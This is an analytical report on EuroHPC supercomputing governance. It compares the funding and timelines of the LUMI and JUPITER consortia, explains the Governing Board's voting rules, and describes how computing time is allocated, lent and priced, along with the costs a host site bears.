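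The 2021 regulation lets a host invite additional states if the Commission agrees first. A new state's contribution cannot change the Union's payment, ownership rights or percentage of access time. Without this rule, the partners could admit a new contributor, recalculate everyone's percentage and leave the Union with less time than it had paid for. That would reduce the time available to researchers in countries outside the consortium, who depend on the Union's share.

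EuroHPC therefore kept its half of LUMI, and the Dutch share had to come out of the half that belonged to the other ten states. The regulation lets the states decide among themselves how to make room. If a newcomer takes 2% of the whole machine, the older members' combined share falls from 50% to 48%. If they all give up time in proportion to their shares, a state with 10% drops to 9.6% and a state with 2% drops to 1.92%. Alternatively, one large member could sell the full 2%, and the others would lose nothing.

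The states also have to agree on a price for a newcomer's share. The partners originally planned to run LUMI from 2021 to 2026 on a budget of EUR 202 million. At that budget, 2% of the machine costs about EUR 4 million for all six years, or about EUR 2 million for the last three. A careful newcomer would offer less, because by then newer machines do more work per euro. The older members might reply that they, unlike the newcomer, had carried the risk of delay.

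The Dutch use LUMI for a small number of large projects. SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, handled requests for 25 projects on LUMI in 2024 and for 992 on Snellius, the national supercomputer. Researchers with large requests apply to NWO, the Dutch research council, once Snellius is too small for their work. According to Holland High Tech (2024), they should already have some experience using LUMI.

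SURF has also joined the Jules Verne consortium, the French-led group behind Alice Recoque (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The Netherlands hosts none of EuroHPC's twelve supercomputers, but it will have a stake in two, with launch dates five years apart. This is a sensible way for a medium-sized country to use consortia, because the country doesn't depend on one machine arriving on time and can leave one group without losing all its access.

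Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain also have consortia, each with a large host country and a few smaller partners. LUMI is unusual mainly for the number of states in its consortium.

### JUPITER's simpler arrangement

JUPITER has a budget of EUR 500 million for purchase and operation. EuroHPC provides EUR 250 million from Union funds, and the German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia provide EUR 125 million each.

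Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large national research centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, hosts JUPITER. Its supercomputing centre belongs to the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an association that also includes the national centres in Stuttgart and in Garching, near Munich. Researchers at German institutions apply for JUPITER time through the Gauss Centre's national calls, much as they did for Jülich's earlier machines. Germany therefore did not need a new system like Puhuri to divide its half among countries.

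EuroHPC chose Jülich in June 2022 and signed the hosting agreement that December. In October 2023 it signed a contract worth EUR 273 million with ParTec, a German supercomputing company, and Eviden, then the computing business of the French group Atos. The price covers delivery, installation and maintenance.

Jülich built a new data centre for JUPITER from prefabricated modules, which is faster than putting up a conventional building and makes parts easier to replace later. In 2024 it installed JEDI, a small system with the same technology, so that research teams could adapt their programs before JUPITER arrived. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025, and it reached an exaflop on the LINPACK benchmark that November.

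Germany gets far more computing time from JUPITER than any member of the LUMI consortium gets from LUMI. Its half of JUPITER provides about 500 petaflops for EUR 250 million, while the eleven LUMI states share half of about 380 petaflops for EUR 101 million. Both work out at roughly EUR 0.5 million per petaflop, including running costs, although one might have expected JUPITER to be clearly cheaper because it is three years newer. The comparison is crude because the two budgets may not cover the same years or services, but it gives no sign that the LUMI states paid extra for having so many partners.

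Germany also carries more risk. The two German ministries have to cover any rise in running costs that the Union does not share, whereas the LUMI states can spread it over eleven budgets. But two ministries in one country can settle such a problem in a few meetings.

### Which arrangement was faster

| | LUMI | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| National payers | 11 states, up from 9 in 2019 | Germany: federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia |
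| Total budget | Just over EUR 202 million | EUR 500 million |
| Purchase price or contract | EUR 144.5 million | EUR 273 million |
| Supplier | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | ParTec and Eviden |
| Host selected | June 2019 | June 2022 |
| Hosting agreement | November 2019 | December 2022 |
| Purchase contract | October 2020 | October 2023 |
| Inauguration | June 2022 | September 2025 |
| Present LINPACK speed first listed | November 2023 | November 2025 |
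| How national users apply | Through their own country's procedure | Through the Gauss Centre's calls |

The group of nine or ten governments behind LUMI took no longer to reach a supply contract than the single government behind JUPITER. Both projects needed 16 months from the selection of the host to the contract. From selection to inauguration, LUMI took 36 months and JUPITER took 39.

The inauguration dates make LUMI look quicker to complete than it was, however, because it opened at only 40% of its present speed, while JUPITER opened close to full speed. LUMI took 53 months from the selection of its host to the first TOP500 listing of its present speed, and JUPITER took 41. This measure is also imperfect, since a centre can add equipment well before it submits a new result to the list.

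LUMI opened later than planned. When CSC signed the hosting agreement, the partners expected the machine to start work at the beginning of 2021. By October 2020 they were promising mid-2021, although Koski said in the same announcement that the procurement had stayed on schedule despite the pandemic. In February 2021, ENCCS (2021), Sweden's national competence centre for supercomputing, told users to expect an opening in two phases from late summer. The part with general-purpose processors was in place by January 2022, and the inauguration followed in June, about a year and a half after the original date.

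The number of partners probably had little to do with this. HPE had agreed to build most of LUMI's computing power from a generation of AMD graphics processors that was not yet on the market, and it had to deliver during a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. A single buyer would have had the same trouble. The partners' main promise was that LUMI would be among the world's five fastest supercomputers, and it entered the list in third place.

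JUPITER came later than the EU had planned, but much of the delay occurred before EuroHPC ordered it. The Council had expected Europe to reach exascale between 2022 and 2024, and EuroHPC did not sign the contract until October 2023.

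## How votes are divided between the EU and the states

EuroHPC's Governing Board chose the sites for LUMI and JUPITER and makes the other major decisions. The Commission appoints one representative to the board, as does each Participating State. There are now 39 Participating States, 27 in the EU and 12 outside it, according to EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*. The representatives must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote under rules that the Council of the European Union set out in EuroHPC's statutes, an annex to the 2021 regulation.

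The Union always holds 50% of the votes, which it cannot split, and the states share the other 50%. No decision can pass without the Union's votes, so the states cannot spend EU money on a machine that the Commission opposes. To pass anything, the Commission also needs broad support among the states entitled to vote.

The Union keeps its 50 votes even when it pays less than half, as it does for mid-range machines.

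The way the states divide their own 50 votes depends on the subject. The table assumes that all 39 states can vote.

| Subject | States that vote | Support needed besides the Union's |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | All 39, equally | 20 states |
| Plans for new machines, choice of host | The 27 EU states | 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population |
| A machine's tender, and its later transfer, sale or decommissioning | The states that pay for it, by contribution | States that paid at least half of the national part |
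| Research, skills, network links, international cooperation | All 39 equally, then the 27 EU states | 22 states, then 15 EU states with at least 65% of the EU's population |

All these thresholds are based on the total number of votes held, so a state's absence has the same effect as a vote against.

### Equal votes on administration

On administrative matters, the 39 states share 50 votes equally, about 1.3 each, so Malta counts for as much as Germany. The rule protects small states, but it also means that a routine budget needs the support of 20 governments if there is no consensus.

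The Board uses this rule to admit or expel members, appoint the executive director and set the conditions for using the Union share of computing time. Admission has become harder. Under the 2018 statutes, which EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)8* (2018) reproduces, an eligible country became a member by notifying the Board that it accepted the rules. Since 2021 it has had to apply and explain how its national strategy fits EuroHPC's aims, and the Board can reject the application.

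The Commission's influence over the executive director goes beyond its votes. It draws up the list of candidates, and the Board can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it.

### EU states choose the host

Plans to buy machines and decisions on where to put them need the approval of the Union and of at least 55% of the EU member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of all the member states' combined population. Non-EU states have no vote at this stage, even if they will help pay for the machine.

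The count of states protects small countries, because any thirteen states can block a choice of host, whatever their size. The population test also lets large countries block a choice. Germany, France and Italy can do so together because they have nearly half of the EU's population. When ministers vote in the Council, a blocking minority must include at least four states, but EuroHPC's statutes contain no such condition.

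This rule is probably the most likely to cause a long negotiation, since a broad coalition must agree on a host and most of its members will not be chosen. The Board can make agreement easier by choosing several hosts in the same round.

In January 2026, the Council of the European Union applied the same rule to the choice of AI Gigafactories. It gave the states that pay for each site weighted votes on matters concerning that site's public governance body.

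### Payers choose the supplier

Once EuroHPC has a host for a machine, the states that pay for the machine take over decisions about it. Their votes are proportional to their contributions, and a decision needs 75 of the 100 votes. They vote on launching the tender, choosing the winning bid and, years later, transferring, selling or decommissioning the machine. They do not vote on daily operation, which is the computing centre's job under the hosting agreement. EuroHPC's executive director monitors the centre's work.

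A proposal needs 75 votes to pass. With the Union's 50 votes and the support of states that paid a fraction *p* of the national part, it gets 50 + 50*p* votes, so it passes if *p* is at least one half. A state that paid more than half can therefore block a decision alone. It can also pass one with only the Commission's support, so the other payers' votes don't affect the outcome.

In the earlier example of a EUR 500 million machine, states A, B and C split the national half 60:30:10, which gives them 30, 15 and 5 votes. The Union and A can pass a decision with their combined 80 votes, but the Union, B and C fall short with 70. B and C therefore cannot change any result, although they pay EUR 100 million between them.

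If the three states split the cost 45:35:20 instead, they have 22.5, 17.5 and 10 votes. The Union and A together have 72.5, which is not enough, but the Union and any two states have enough. C's 20% share therefore gives it as much influence over the outcome as A's 45%. For a small partner, whether the host's share exceeds half matters more than the exact size of its own share.

How costs are accounted for can also determine whether a state can block decisions alone. Running costs that a state covers in kind count towards its votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. Suppose two states each pay EUR 75 million towards a purchase, and one of them also covers EUR 60 million of running costs in kind. If those costs aren't certified, each state has 25 votes and neither can block a decision alone. If they are certified, the state that covers them has contributed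 EUR 135 million of the EUR 210 million total, which gives it about 32 votes, enough to block a decision alone.

The statutes do not specify whether the votes a state loses by defaulting still count towards the total of 100, which matters when that state is a large payer. If they do, a default by A in the 60:30:10 example leaves the Union, B and C with 70 votes, too few to award a tender or sell the machine. The Board could still expel A, because expulsion is an administrative matter on which all states vote equally. A consortium would do well to specify in its own agreement whether suspended votes count before a member defaults.

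### The rule applied to JUPITER and LUMI

Germany pays the whole national half of JUPITER, so it has all 50 of the states' votes. North Rhine-Westphalia provides half of the German money but has no separate vote in EuroHPC. The Commission and Germany had to agree on the supplier, and they will have to agree on what eventually happens to the machine. The other 38 states have no vote on either question. This should be the quickest of the voting rules because only two parties have to agree, but if they disagree, nobody else can break the tie.

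When the Council replaced the founding regulation in 2021, it kept the 2018 voting rules in force for machines bought under the older statutes, including LUMI. This makes little difference for LUMI, because the 2018 text reproduced by EU Monitor also weights votes by contribution and sets the same 75% threshold.

The states' half of LUMI's budget is about EUR 101 million, so a state would have to contribute more than about EUR 50.5 million to block alone. Only Finland, the largest contributor, could have reached that level. If Finland contributed 52% of the states' half, it would have 26 votes, and it and the Commission could together decide any question. If it contributed 48%, or about EUR 4 million less, it would have 24 votes, and they would need one more. Norway could provide it, since it has roughly 2% of the whole machine and therefore about 2 votes.

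A state that joins a consortium late could change this balance. Suppose Finland had 52% of the national part and a new member took 4%, with every older member giving up share in proportion. Finland would drop to 49.9% and lose its power to block alone. Late joiners usually bring little money, and the 2018 regulation limits them to a marginal fraction of the total cost, but even a small payment can matter when one member is close to half.

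The main decision left for LUMI under this rule is what to do with the machine when EuroHPC gives it up, which the 2018 regulation allows from four years after the acceptance test. Norway will have a vote on this decision, although it had none on where to put LUMI.

### Two votes on research, and a national veto

The Board decides on research grants in two stages. In the first, all states have equal votes, and a proposal needs the support of the Union and at least 55% of the states, or 22 of 39. In the second, it needs the same majority of EU states and population that is required to choose a host. The Council of the European Union extended this procedure to quantum research in 2026, but decisions on quantum computers follow the rules for buying machines.

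The first stage gives small and non-EU states a real say. A proposal backed by only 15 EU states also needs the support of seven of the 12 non-EU states. The second stage prevents a group of mostly small or non-EU states from directing the EU's research money. All 12 non-EU states and ten EU states could together win the first vote, but they would lose the second.

On paper this is the slowest of the rules, because one round of grants can require three decisions with two stages each. The Board must adopt the research part of the annual programme, approve the launch of each call for proposals and approve the list of winners. Consensus removes the need for most of this voting. The Board also has expert rankings to use. In a decision on grants for international cooperation on AI Factories, EuroHPC JU records that the Board approved a ranking based on independent experts' work.

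A state that loses the vote can still veto the use of its own money. Suppose a project has partners in Spain and Poland, and both governments are due to top up the Union's grant. Poland can refuse to pay for the Polish partner, but it cannot stop the Union's payment or Spain's. The Polish partner must then find the money elsewhere or leave the project, and the Spanish partner may have to wait while it looks.

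The veto makes joining safer for a government, because other members cannot force it to fund research it considers a waste. The veto also weakens joint planning. In its *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), the European Commission complains that some states have "negative priorities", meaning subjects they will not fund, and that national budgets run on different schedules. It says EuroHPC takes an average of 250.7 days to award a grant, which it considers far too long in a fast-moving field, and that partners must often complete slow national procedures before they can start.

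### Leaving with six months' notice

Any member can leave EuroHPC by notifying the executive director. Its membership ends six months later, and it cannot reverse the decision. The member must still meet the obligations that EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice.

A state can therefore leave EuroHPC much faster than it can stop paying for a machine. In the 60:30:10 example, if C gives notice at the end of the second year, it should still expect to owe its EUR 2 million a year for the remaining three years. It also cannot transfer its membership to another country without the Board's agreement.

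It may owe this money without having a vote. The Council of the European Union let former members that helped pay for machines under the 2018 regulation keep their votes on those machines. The statutes contain no similar rule for later machines. A small partner in a newer machine should try to get some protection in the consortium agreement.

EuroHPC can continue if any one state leaves, even Germany. The procedure for closing it starts automatically if the Union leaves or if all the other members do.

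### Delays without a reported deadlock

The European Commission's evaluation reports no deadlock on the Board and gives no vote counts. The Commission does criticise how the Board prepares its decisions, calling the process for discussing the work programme "still not well defined". It wants earlier talks with its own departments to avoid delays in approving and launching projects.

The Commission is an interested party. It holds half of the votes and complains in the evaluation that EuroHPC's activities do not match its priorities closely enough. A government might well see some of the same delay as useful scrutiny. But the Commission also admits that for almost two years it left several states unsure whether they could use their EU recovery money for EuroHPC projects, a problem that no change in the voting rules would have fixed.

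Much of the bargaining probably takes place before the Board meets. The executive director and the Board's chair hold workshops before the members discuss and vote on each work programme. A proposal that lacks support can be changed or dropped at this stage, and the voting record would not show it.

The Board has been able to act. The list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* had reached number 65 for 2026 by mid-November, and the Board had amended that year's work programme and budget nine times. On 17 November EuroHPC published decisions to cancel one tender for an industrial-grade supercomputer and launch another. The list gives titles and dates but no votes, so readers cannot tell from it how many decisions were close. The delays that the Commission describes came mainly from poor preparation and national funding procedures, so lower voting thresholds would probably not have shortened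 them much.

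## How computing time is divided and awarded

The Union's share of a EuroHPC machine's computing time equals the share of the machine's cost that it pays. This share cannot exceed 50% for a high-end machine or 35% for a mid-range one. The states that pay the rest of the cost get the rest of the time. EuroHPC awards the Union's share to users across Europe, mostly through open competitions, and each paying state awards its own share under its own rules.

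### From a whole machine to a 2% share

Suppose a high-end machine has 10,000 GPUs, four in each of its 2,500 nodes. They provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year (10,000 × 24 × 365), or 83.2 million if maintenance takes 5%. The Union pays half of the machine's cost, three states pay 38%, 10% and 2%, and the states agree to divide their time in proportion to their payments.

| Payer | Share of cost and time | GPU-hours per year |
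|---|---|---|
| Union | 50% | 41.6 million |
| Host country | 38% | 31.6 million |
| Larger partner | 10% | 8.3 million |
| Smaller partner | 2% | 1.7 million |
| Total | 100% | 83.2 million |

The smaller partner's time equals about 190 GPUs running all year. A team that needs 1,000 GPUs for ten days uses 240,000 GPU-hours, so this state could support six such projects and have some time left for smaller ones.

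The law fixes only the Union's percentage of the computing time. The Council of the European Union left the states in a consortium to divide their share by agreement, so they could give the host a little extra for providing the site. The LUMI states divide their time in proportion to what each paid, which is easier to defend to a finance ministry.

For a high-end machine, the Union's share of computing time depends on its share of the total cost of ownership, which includes running costs. In the earlier example, higher electricity prices raised the cost of a machine from EUR 500 million to EUR 600 million while the Union still paid EUR 250 million. Its share of the cost fell from 50% to 41.7%, so its share of the time should fall too. The states would at least get more computing time for their extra money. This adjustment would probably come late, because EuroHPC awards much of its time for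 a year at once.

So far the Union has generally paid the maximum. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists a purchase budget of EUR 567.8 million for exascale machines, of which the Union pays exactly half. For mid-range machines and upgrades, the Union pays EUR 53.6 million of EUR 153.1 million, or 35%.

The Union pays at most 35% of the cost of an upgrade, even on a machine where it paid half of the original price. It keeps its old percentage of the original capacity and gets the same percentage of the added capacity as it paid of the upgrade's cost. If an upgrade adds 20 million GPU-hours to the machine above and the Union pays 35%, it gets 7 million of them. Its total rises to 48.6 million, but its share of the larger machine drops to about 47%.

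### How researchers apply for the Union share

Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply if they are in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. For machines that EuroHPC bought under the 2018 regulation, including LUMI, eligibility outside the EU depends instead on association with the older Horizon 2020 programme. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, British researchers can use several of these machines under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Researchers from elsewhere in the world can join a project on LUMI if its leader works in the EU or an associated country.

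EuroHPC runs several kinds of call, depending on how much time a project needs and how ready its software is.

| Call | Purpose | Deadlines in 2026 | Length of award | Planned time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how a program performs on a particular machine | Monthly | 2 or 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving programs | Monthly | 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks |
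| Regular | Large projects | March and September | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Very large projects | April and October | 12 months | 6 months |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Scientific AI and data-heavy work | Every two months | 12 months | 1 month |

A new team would normally start with a small award. EuroHPC JU (2025) offers Benchmark Access so that teams can test their programs before they apply for a Regular or Extreme Scale award. A program that runs well on ten nodes may waste most of a thousand because its processors spend their time waiting for data from one another. If the tests reveal this problem, the team can use Development Access to fix it (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

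The large calls have separate tracks for science, industry and public administration, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*. Extreme Scale applicants can request time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 or JUPITER, as LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* explains.

Regular Access has a high minimum request. In one 2025 round, EuroHPC offered 309,181 node-hours on LUMI's GPU section and accepted requests for between 20,000 and 150,000 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). That was enough for at most fifteen projects, and two requests of the maximum size would have used almost all of it. On Vega's GPU section in Slovenia, EuroHPC offered 48,060 node-hours with a minimum request of 25,000, which left room for only one project. A group that needs less than the minimum has to apply through a call for smaller allocations or use its country's own machines.

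For large proposals, staff from the computing centres and other technical reviewers check that the program can run efficiently on the chosen machine, and scientists judge the proposal's excellence, its likely impact and the quality of its plan. Panels then compare the proposals in each field, and the Governing Board approves the final selection. PRACE ran this process for EuroHPC until the end of 2022, when EuroHPC took it over.

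The Board's recent decisions roughly match the planned waiting times. The twelfth Regular round closed on 30 March 2026, and EuroHPC JU published the Board's approval on 27 July, about four months later. The eighth Extreme Scale round closed on 27 April, and the approval was published on 17 November, almost seven months later. A climate research group can plan around such a delay, but a company training an AI model may find its design out of date before it gets access to the machine.

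Successful applicants pay nothing for their computing time, but they must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, take part in events about their results and submit a final report. Most must also follow open-science rules, which require them to share the knowledge they gain. The Council exempted small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) doing private innovation, since few start-ups would use a machine if they had to publish what they learned on it.

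Some projects can bypass the competition. The law lets the Board write special rules for projects it considers strategic for the Union. EuroHPC JU records that the Board approved such rules in June 2022 and that November endorsed the choice of Destination Earth, a Commission-led programme that simulates the planet's climate in great detail. The Board endorsed it again in October 2026 for 2027 and 2028. Such long simulations need dependable access, which a yearly competition cannot guarantee, but reserving time for the Commission's programme leaves less for other scientists to compete for.

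### Faster access for AI companies, and paid use

The European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* explains that in 2024 the Council asked the Board to set special conditions for access to AI supercomputers, to suit start-ups as well as researchers. EuroHPC had already opened a call for AI and data-intensive projects that April. Guerreiro's *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (2024) reports that it had simplified the review by November. Two experts read each proposal, without a panel meeting or ranking. Proposals above a quality threshold each received a fixed amount of computing time, in order of arrival, until none was left. EuroHPC aimed to finish the process within a month.

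This suits a start-up whose plans change every few weeks. However, an adequate proposal submitted on Monday can take computing time from an excellent one submitted on Friday. This hardly matters when demand is low, but when many good teams want the same GPUs, awarding time quickly lowers the quality of the projects chosen.

EuroHPC now has separate AI calls for scientists and for companies. Companies can apply through Playground (for first experiments), Fast Lane (for firms that already know what they need) or Large Scale. In *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025), EuroHPC JU promises SMEs and start-ups free access within a few days.

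A company that wants time for ordinary commercial work must pay market prices. The Council capped this use at 20% of the Union share of each machine, which is 10% of a high-end machine's total time when the Union has half. The legal cap covers only paid commercial use, so free time for an SME's research does not count towards it. LUMI describes the limit more broadly, as 20% for industry and SMEs.

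EuroHPC JU (2021) planned to calculate a separate price for each machine from its total cost of ownership, while keeping prices comparable to the market's. If the 10,000-GPU machine costs EUR 500 million over five years, each GPU-hour costs about EUR 1.20. Selling the full 10% of its time at that price would bring in EUR 10 million a year, half of the Union's EUR 20 million contribution to running costs in the earlier example.

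The two pricing principles can conflict. Commercial rental prices for a GPU tend to fall once a faster model is available, but the machine's cost per hour stays the same or rises. EuroHPC would then have to charge either less than the time costs or more than customers would pay elsewhere. The paid service may never have mattered much. In guidance from about the end of 2024, EuroHPC simply told applicants that access was free of charge.

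### Two national routes to LUMI

LUMI describes the national shares as an extension of each country's own computing resources, and Norway and Belgium have applied this idea differently.

Norway awards its LUMI time together with time on its national machines, so its committee can consider all the country's computing needs at once and save LUMI for projects too big for a Norwegian machine. Belgium runs separate calls for LUMI. A Belgian team that missed the March deadline this year could apply in June, whereas EuroHPC's Regular call had no deadline between March and September.

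Separate national procedures duplicate work. Eleven countries and EuroHPC each need reviewers, deadlines and application forms for the same computer, and a team that applies to two of them has to write two proposals.

### Who has won the time

By December 2025, EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. The average was about 62,000 node-hours per project, but awards varied widely. In the three main calls up to November 2024, a few very large projects received much of the computing time, according to Guerreiro's figures.

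| Call | Projects awarded | Node-hours awarded | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and data-intensive | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |
| Total | 289 | 90 million | 311,000 |

Extreme Scale projects made up about a quarter of the awards and received 70% of the time. This split is defensible because the case for buying these machines is that they can handle problems smaller ones can't. Physics, from particles to the universe, was the largest field, with 29% of projects. Engineering, mathematics and computer science together had 27%, chemistry and materials 24%, Earth science 11%, and biology and medicine 9%.

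Applicants had submitted 427 projects, so 68% succeeded, which is a high rate for research funding. EuroHPC JU nevertheless calls the Regular and Extreme Scale competitions "highly competitive" in its *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026). The high minimum requests and the technical tests probably discourage weak applicants, and demand may have grown since 2024. The success rate counts projects, so it does not show what fraction of the requested hours EuroHPC could provide.

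Companies had received little of this time. The AI and data-intensive call, which EuroHPC aimed at industry and public bodies, accounted for about 1% of the hours. Some companies also won time through the other calls, so their total share was higher. In a separate competition, the AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups received 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. With four GPUs to a node, this is 2 million node-hours, equivalent to 1.4% of the 145 million that EuroHPC had awarded by the end of 2025. Most of these figures predate the new company routes, so they are of little use in judging how well those routes work.

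It is harder to know how much time went unused. EuroHPC's totals count hours awarded, and a team that wins 100,000 node-hours may use only 70,000 because a program fails or a student leaves. The computing centres' annual reports on access time are a better guide to use. High minimum requests can also leave some time unawarded. If one team had won the minimum of 25,000 node-hours on Vega's GPU section, the remaining 23,060 would have been too few for another Regular project.

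A host country that also won a large part of the Union share would benefit twice, first from its national share and then from a pool meant for everyone. Guerreiro's figures by the lead applicant's country allow a rough test of whether this happens. Eight countries had a EuroHPC supercomputer in operation in November 2024.

| Lead applicant's country | EuroHPC supercomputer in operation | Submitted | Awarded | Success rate |
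|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | 92 | 73 | 79% |
| Spain | Yes | 46 | 31 | 67% |
| Germany | No | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| Sweden | No | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| France | No | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| Portugal | Yes | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Denmark | No | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Finland | Yes | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All countries | 8 hosts | 427 | 289 | 68% |

Together the eight hosts won 122 of the 289 awards, or 42%. Their success rate was 71%, against 65% for countries without a machine. Italy accounts for the entire difference, as the other seven hosts won awards for only 49 of their 79 applications, or 62%.

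Italy is an exception. It won a quarter of all awards with about 13% of the EU's population, and its success rate is too far above the others' for chance to explain easily. Italian researchers may have benefited from experience with Leonardo, or Italy may have many strong groups in fields that need supercomputers. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations or show which machine each project used. If Italian-led teams had won a quarter of the hours in the Union's half of Leonardo, they would have received 12.5% of the machine's time on top of Italy's national share.

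Countries can do well in competing for computing time without hosting a supercomputer. Sweden and Denmark had no EuroHPC supercomputer in operation at the time, but each won about two awards per million inhabitants, compared with 1.2 for Italy. Both had shares in LUMI, which probably gave their researchers useful practice.

The more worrying gap is between older and newer EU members. The thirteen countries that have joined since 2004 have more than a fifth of the EU's population, but their researchers led only 15 of the 289 winning projects, about 5%. They submitted only 35 applications, of which 43% succeeded. Czechia and Slovenia each hosted a machine but won no projects, and Bulgaria, another host, does not appear in the chart.

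National shares explain part of this. Czech researchers can use the 65% of Karolina outside the Union share, and Polish researchers can get time on LUMI through their national computing portal, so they have less need to enter a European competition. Researchers from other countries can use the Union share of these machines, so it isn't necessarily idle when local researchers are absent from the awards. IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* describes a developer at NewMind AI, a Turkish company, who won time on Karolina through a EuroHPC call and used it to build AI tools for lawyers.

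An open competition favours countries that already have experienced teams. The law requires the Board to monitor awards by country and type of user, but it sets no national quotas. The Board can shift time between categories of users or propose training and support. EuroHPC has relied heavily on support. The European Commission counts 33 national competence centres that help companies and other newcomers use supercomputers. Before EuroHPC, most member states had no such contact point.

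### Emergencies, security and defence

The Union can also demand computing time without a competition. EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access to any project the Union considers essential for health, climate or another emergency service, for managing a crisis, or for the Union's security and defence. The Board sets the procedure in advance, but the law gives it no vote on individual requests. For example, during a pandemic, a team modelling the spread of a virus could start work without waiting months for peer review.

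The Council did not specify whose time such a project would use. The rule refers to access to "the EuroHPC supercomputers", but it is in an article about the Union share, so it most naturally means that the time comes from that share. Ideally, the hosting agreement would settle this. It would also cover what happens to jobs already running, since an urgent simulation may need thousands of nodes within hours.

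Only the Union can invoke this right. A state with its own emergency has to use its national share or an arrangement such as LUMI's director's share.

Until January 2026, the law also stated that use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications". The Council of the European Union then deleted those words and gave no reason in the amendment's preamble. The law had provided for direct access for security and defence since 2021, and the old wording never banned military work, so the change is smaller than it may seem. But it removed a good reason for the Board to keep military projects out of ordinary calls.

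The ordinary calls still suit few defence projects, because most users must share what they learn and a defence ministry would usually refuse to. A small company is exempt from this duty when it does private innovation, so a drone start-up might now be able to get free computing time, depending on the access conditions that the Board adopts.

This could matter to a state that opposes military research. It can keep such projects out of its national share, but it has no veto over the Union share of a machine it helped to buy. Each of the 39 states has an equal vote on access conditions.

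### Lending spare time

States cannot store unused computing time for later. In January 2026 the Council created a way for EU member states to lend time from their shares of EuroHPC supercomputers, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. A state signs an arrangement with EuroHPC that fixes the amount and the period. The time then becomes part of the Union share, and EuroHPC uses it mainly for research and innovation by start-ups and SMEs.

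Suppose the smaller partner in the first example expects its researchers to use 1.4 million of its 1.7 million GPU-hours this year. It can lend the other 300,000, and a start-up in another country can use them to train a model. The lender gives up almost nothing if its forecast is right.

The lending state also gets almost nothing back. The loan does not count as a contribution to EuroHPC, and the law gives the state no right to borrow time in a later year. If its own researchers need more time, the hours it lent may already have been allocated to others. A cautious ministry will therefore lend late in the year or keep a reserve that goes unused. A credit system would give states a better reason to lend early, but it would add bookkeeping and would have to account for the lower value of an hour on an older machine.

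The Council created a second use for lent time. EuroHPC can hold a Union-wide competition and give the winners free computing time on AI Factories or AI Gigafactories to develop open frontier AI models. Member states can add their own time, but again receive no credit for it.

National machines outside EuroHPC can join its network. If a member state buys an advanced computer with funds from the EU recovery, regional or another programme, it can ask for a EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal. EuroHPC must award the seal if the machine performs well enough, and must then connect the machine to the network. The state can offer time on the machine to users across Europe but doesn't have to.

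The performance test is ambiguous. The machine must be at least equivalent to "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers", which could mean the slowest of them or all of them. Under the first reading, a fairly modest national machine could qualify. The second would require it to match JUPITER, which only a handful of computers in the world can do. The Council surely intended something closer to the first reading, because the second would make the seal almost useless.

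The Union gets no automatic right to computing time when a state puts EU money into a machine with the seal. The same is true of regional funds spent on a EuroHPC machine.

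## Disputes over host sites, suppliers and returns

A government can give its researchers time on a supercomputer it does not host, as ten of the eleven LUMI states do. Governments still compete to host because the host also gets skilled jobs, a stronger national computing centre and a better chance in later competitions. The host also takes on costs and risks that its partners mostly avoid.

### What a host gains and what it bears

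| | Host country | Partner state |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | In proportion to payment, unless the states agree otherwise | The same |
| Jobs and expertise | Operators, technicians and user support at the centre | A few support staff at home |
| Waste heat | Can warm nearby buildings | None |
| Site, power supply and cooling | Usually the host's job | Usually nothing to provide |
| Running costs | Its agreed share | Its agreed share |
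| Late delivery | An empty computer room and waiting researchers | Waiting researchers |
| Next competition | Experience and infrastructure count in its favour | Little advantage |

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which hosts MareNostrum 5, began incurring costs before EuroHPC had chosen a supplier. In the summer of 2021 the centre had no machine on order, but it had already installed transformers with a total capacity of 20 megawatts and cooling towers with 17 megawatts, and had almost finished the computer room, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Public tender for 200 petaflops MareNostrum 5 supercomputer canceled, future uncertain*.

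The spending helped later, because a centre without spare power and cooling would have had to pay for them before installing an upgrade. BSC's operations director, Sergio Girona, had said the equipment would also serve "new components to come". In January 2026 EuroHPC signed a contract for a large AI upgrade, part of which is going into the same data centre, according to *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

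Electricity is a continuing cost. A machine drawing an average of 10 megawatts would cost about EUR 8.8 million a year to power at EUR 100 per megawatt-hour. Selling waste heat recovers only a little of this. A centre that sold two thirds of the energy as heat, at EUR 20 per megawatt-hour, would earn about EUR 1.2 million a year.

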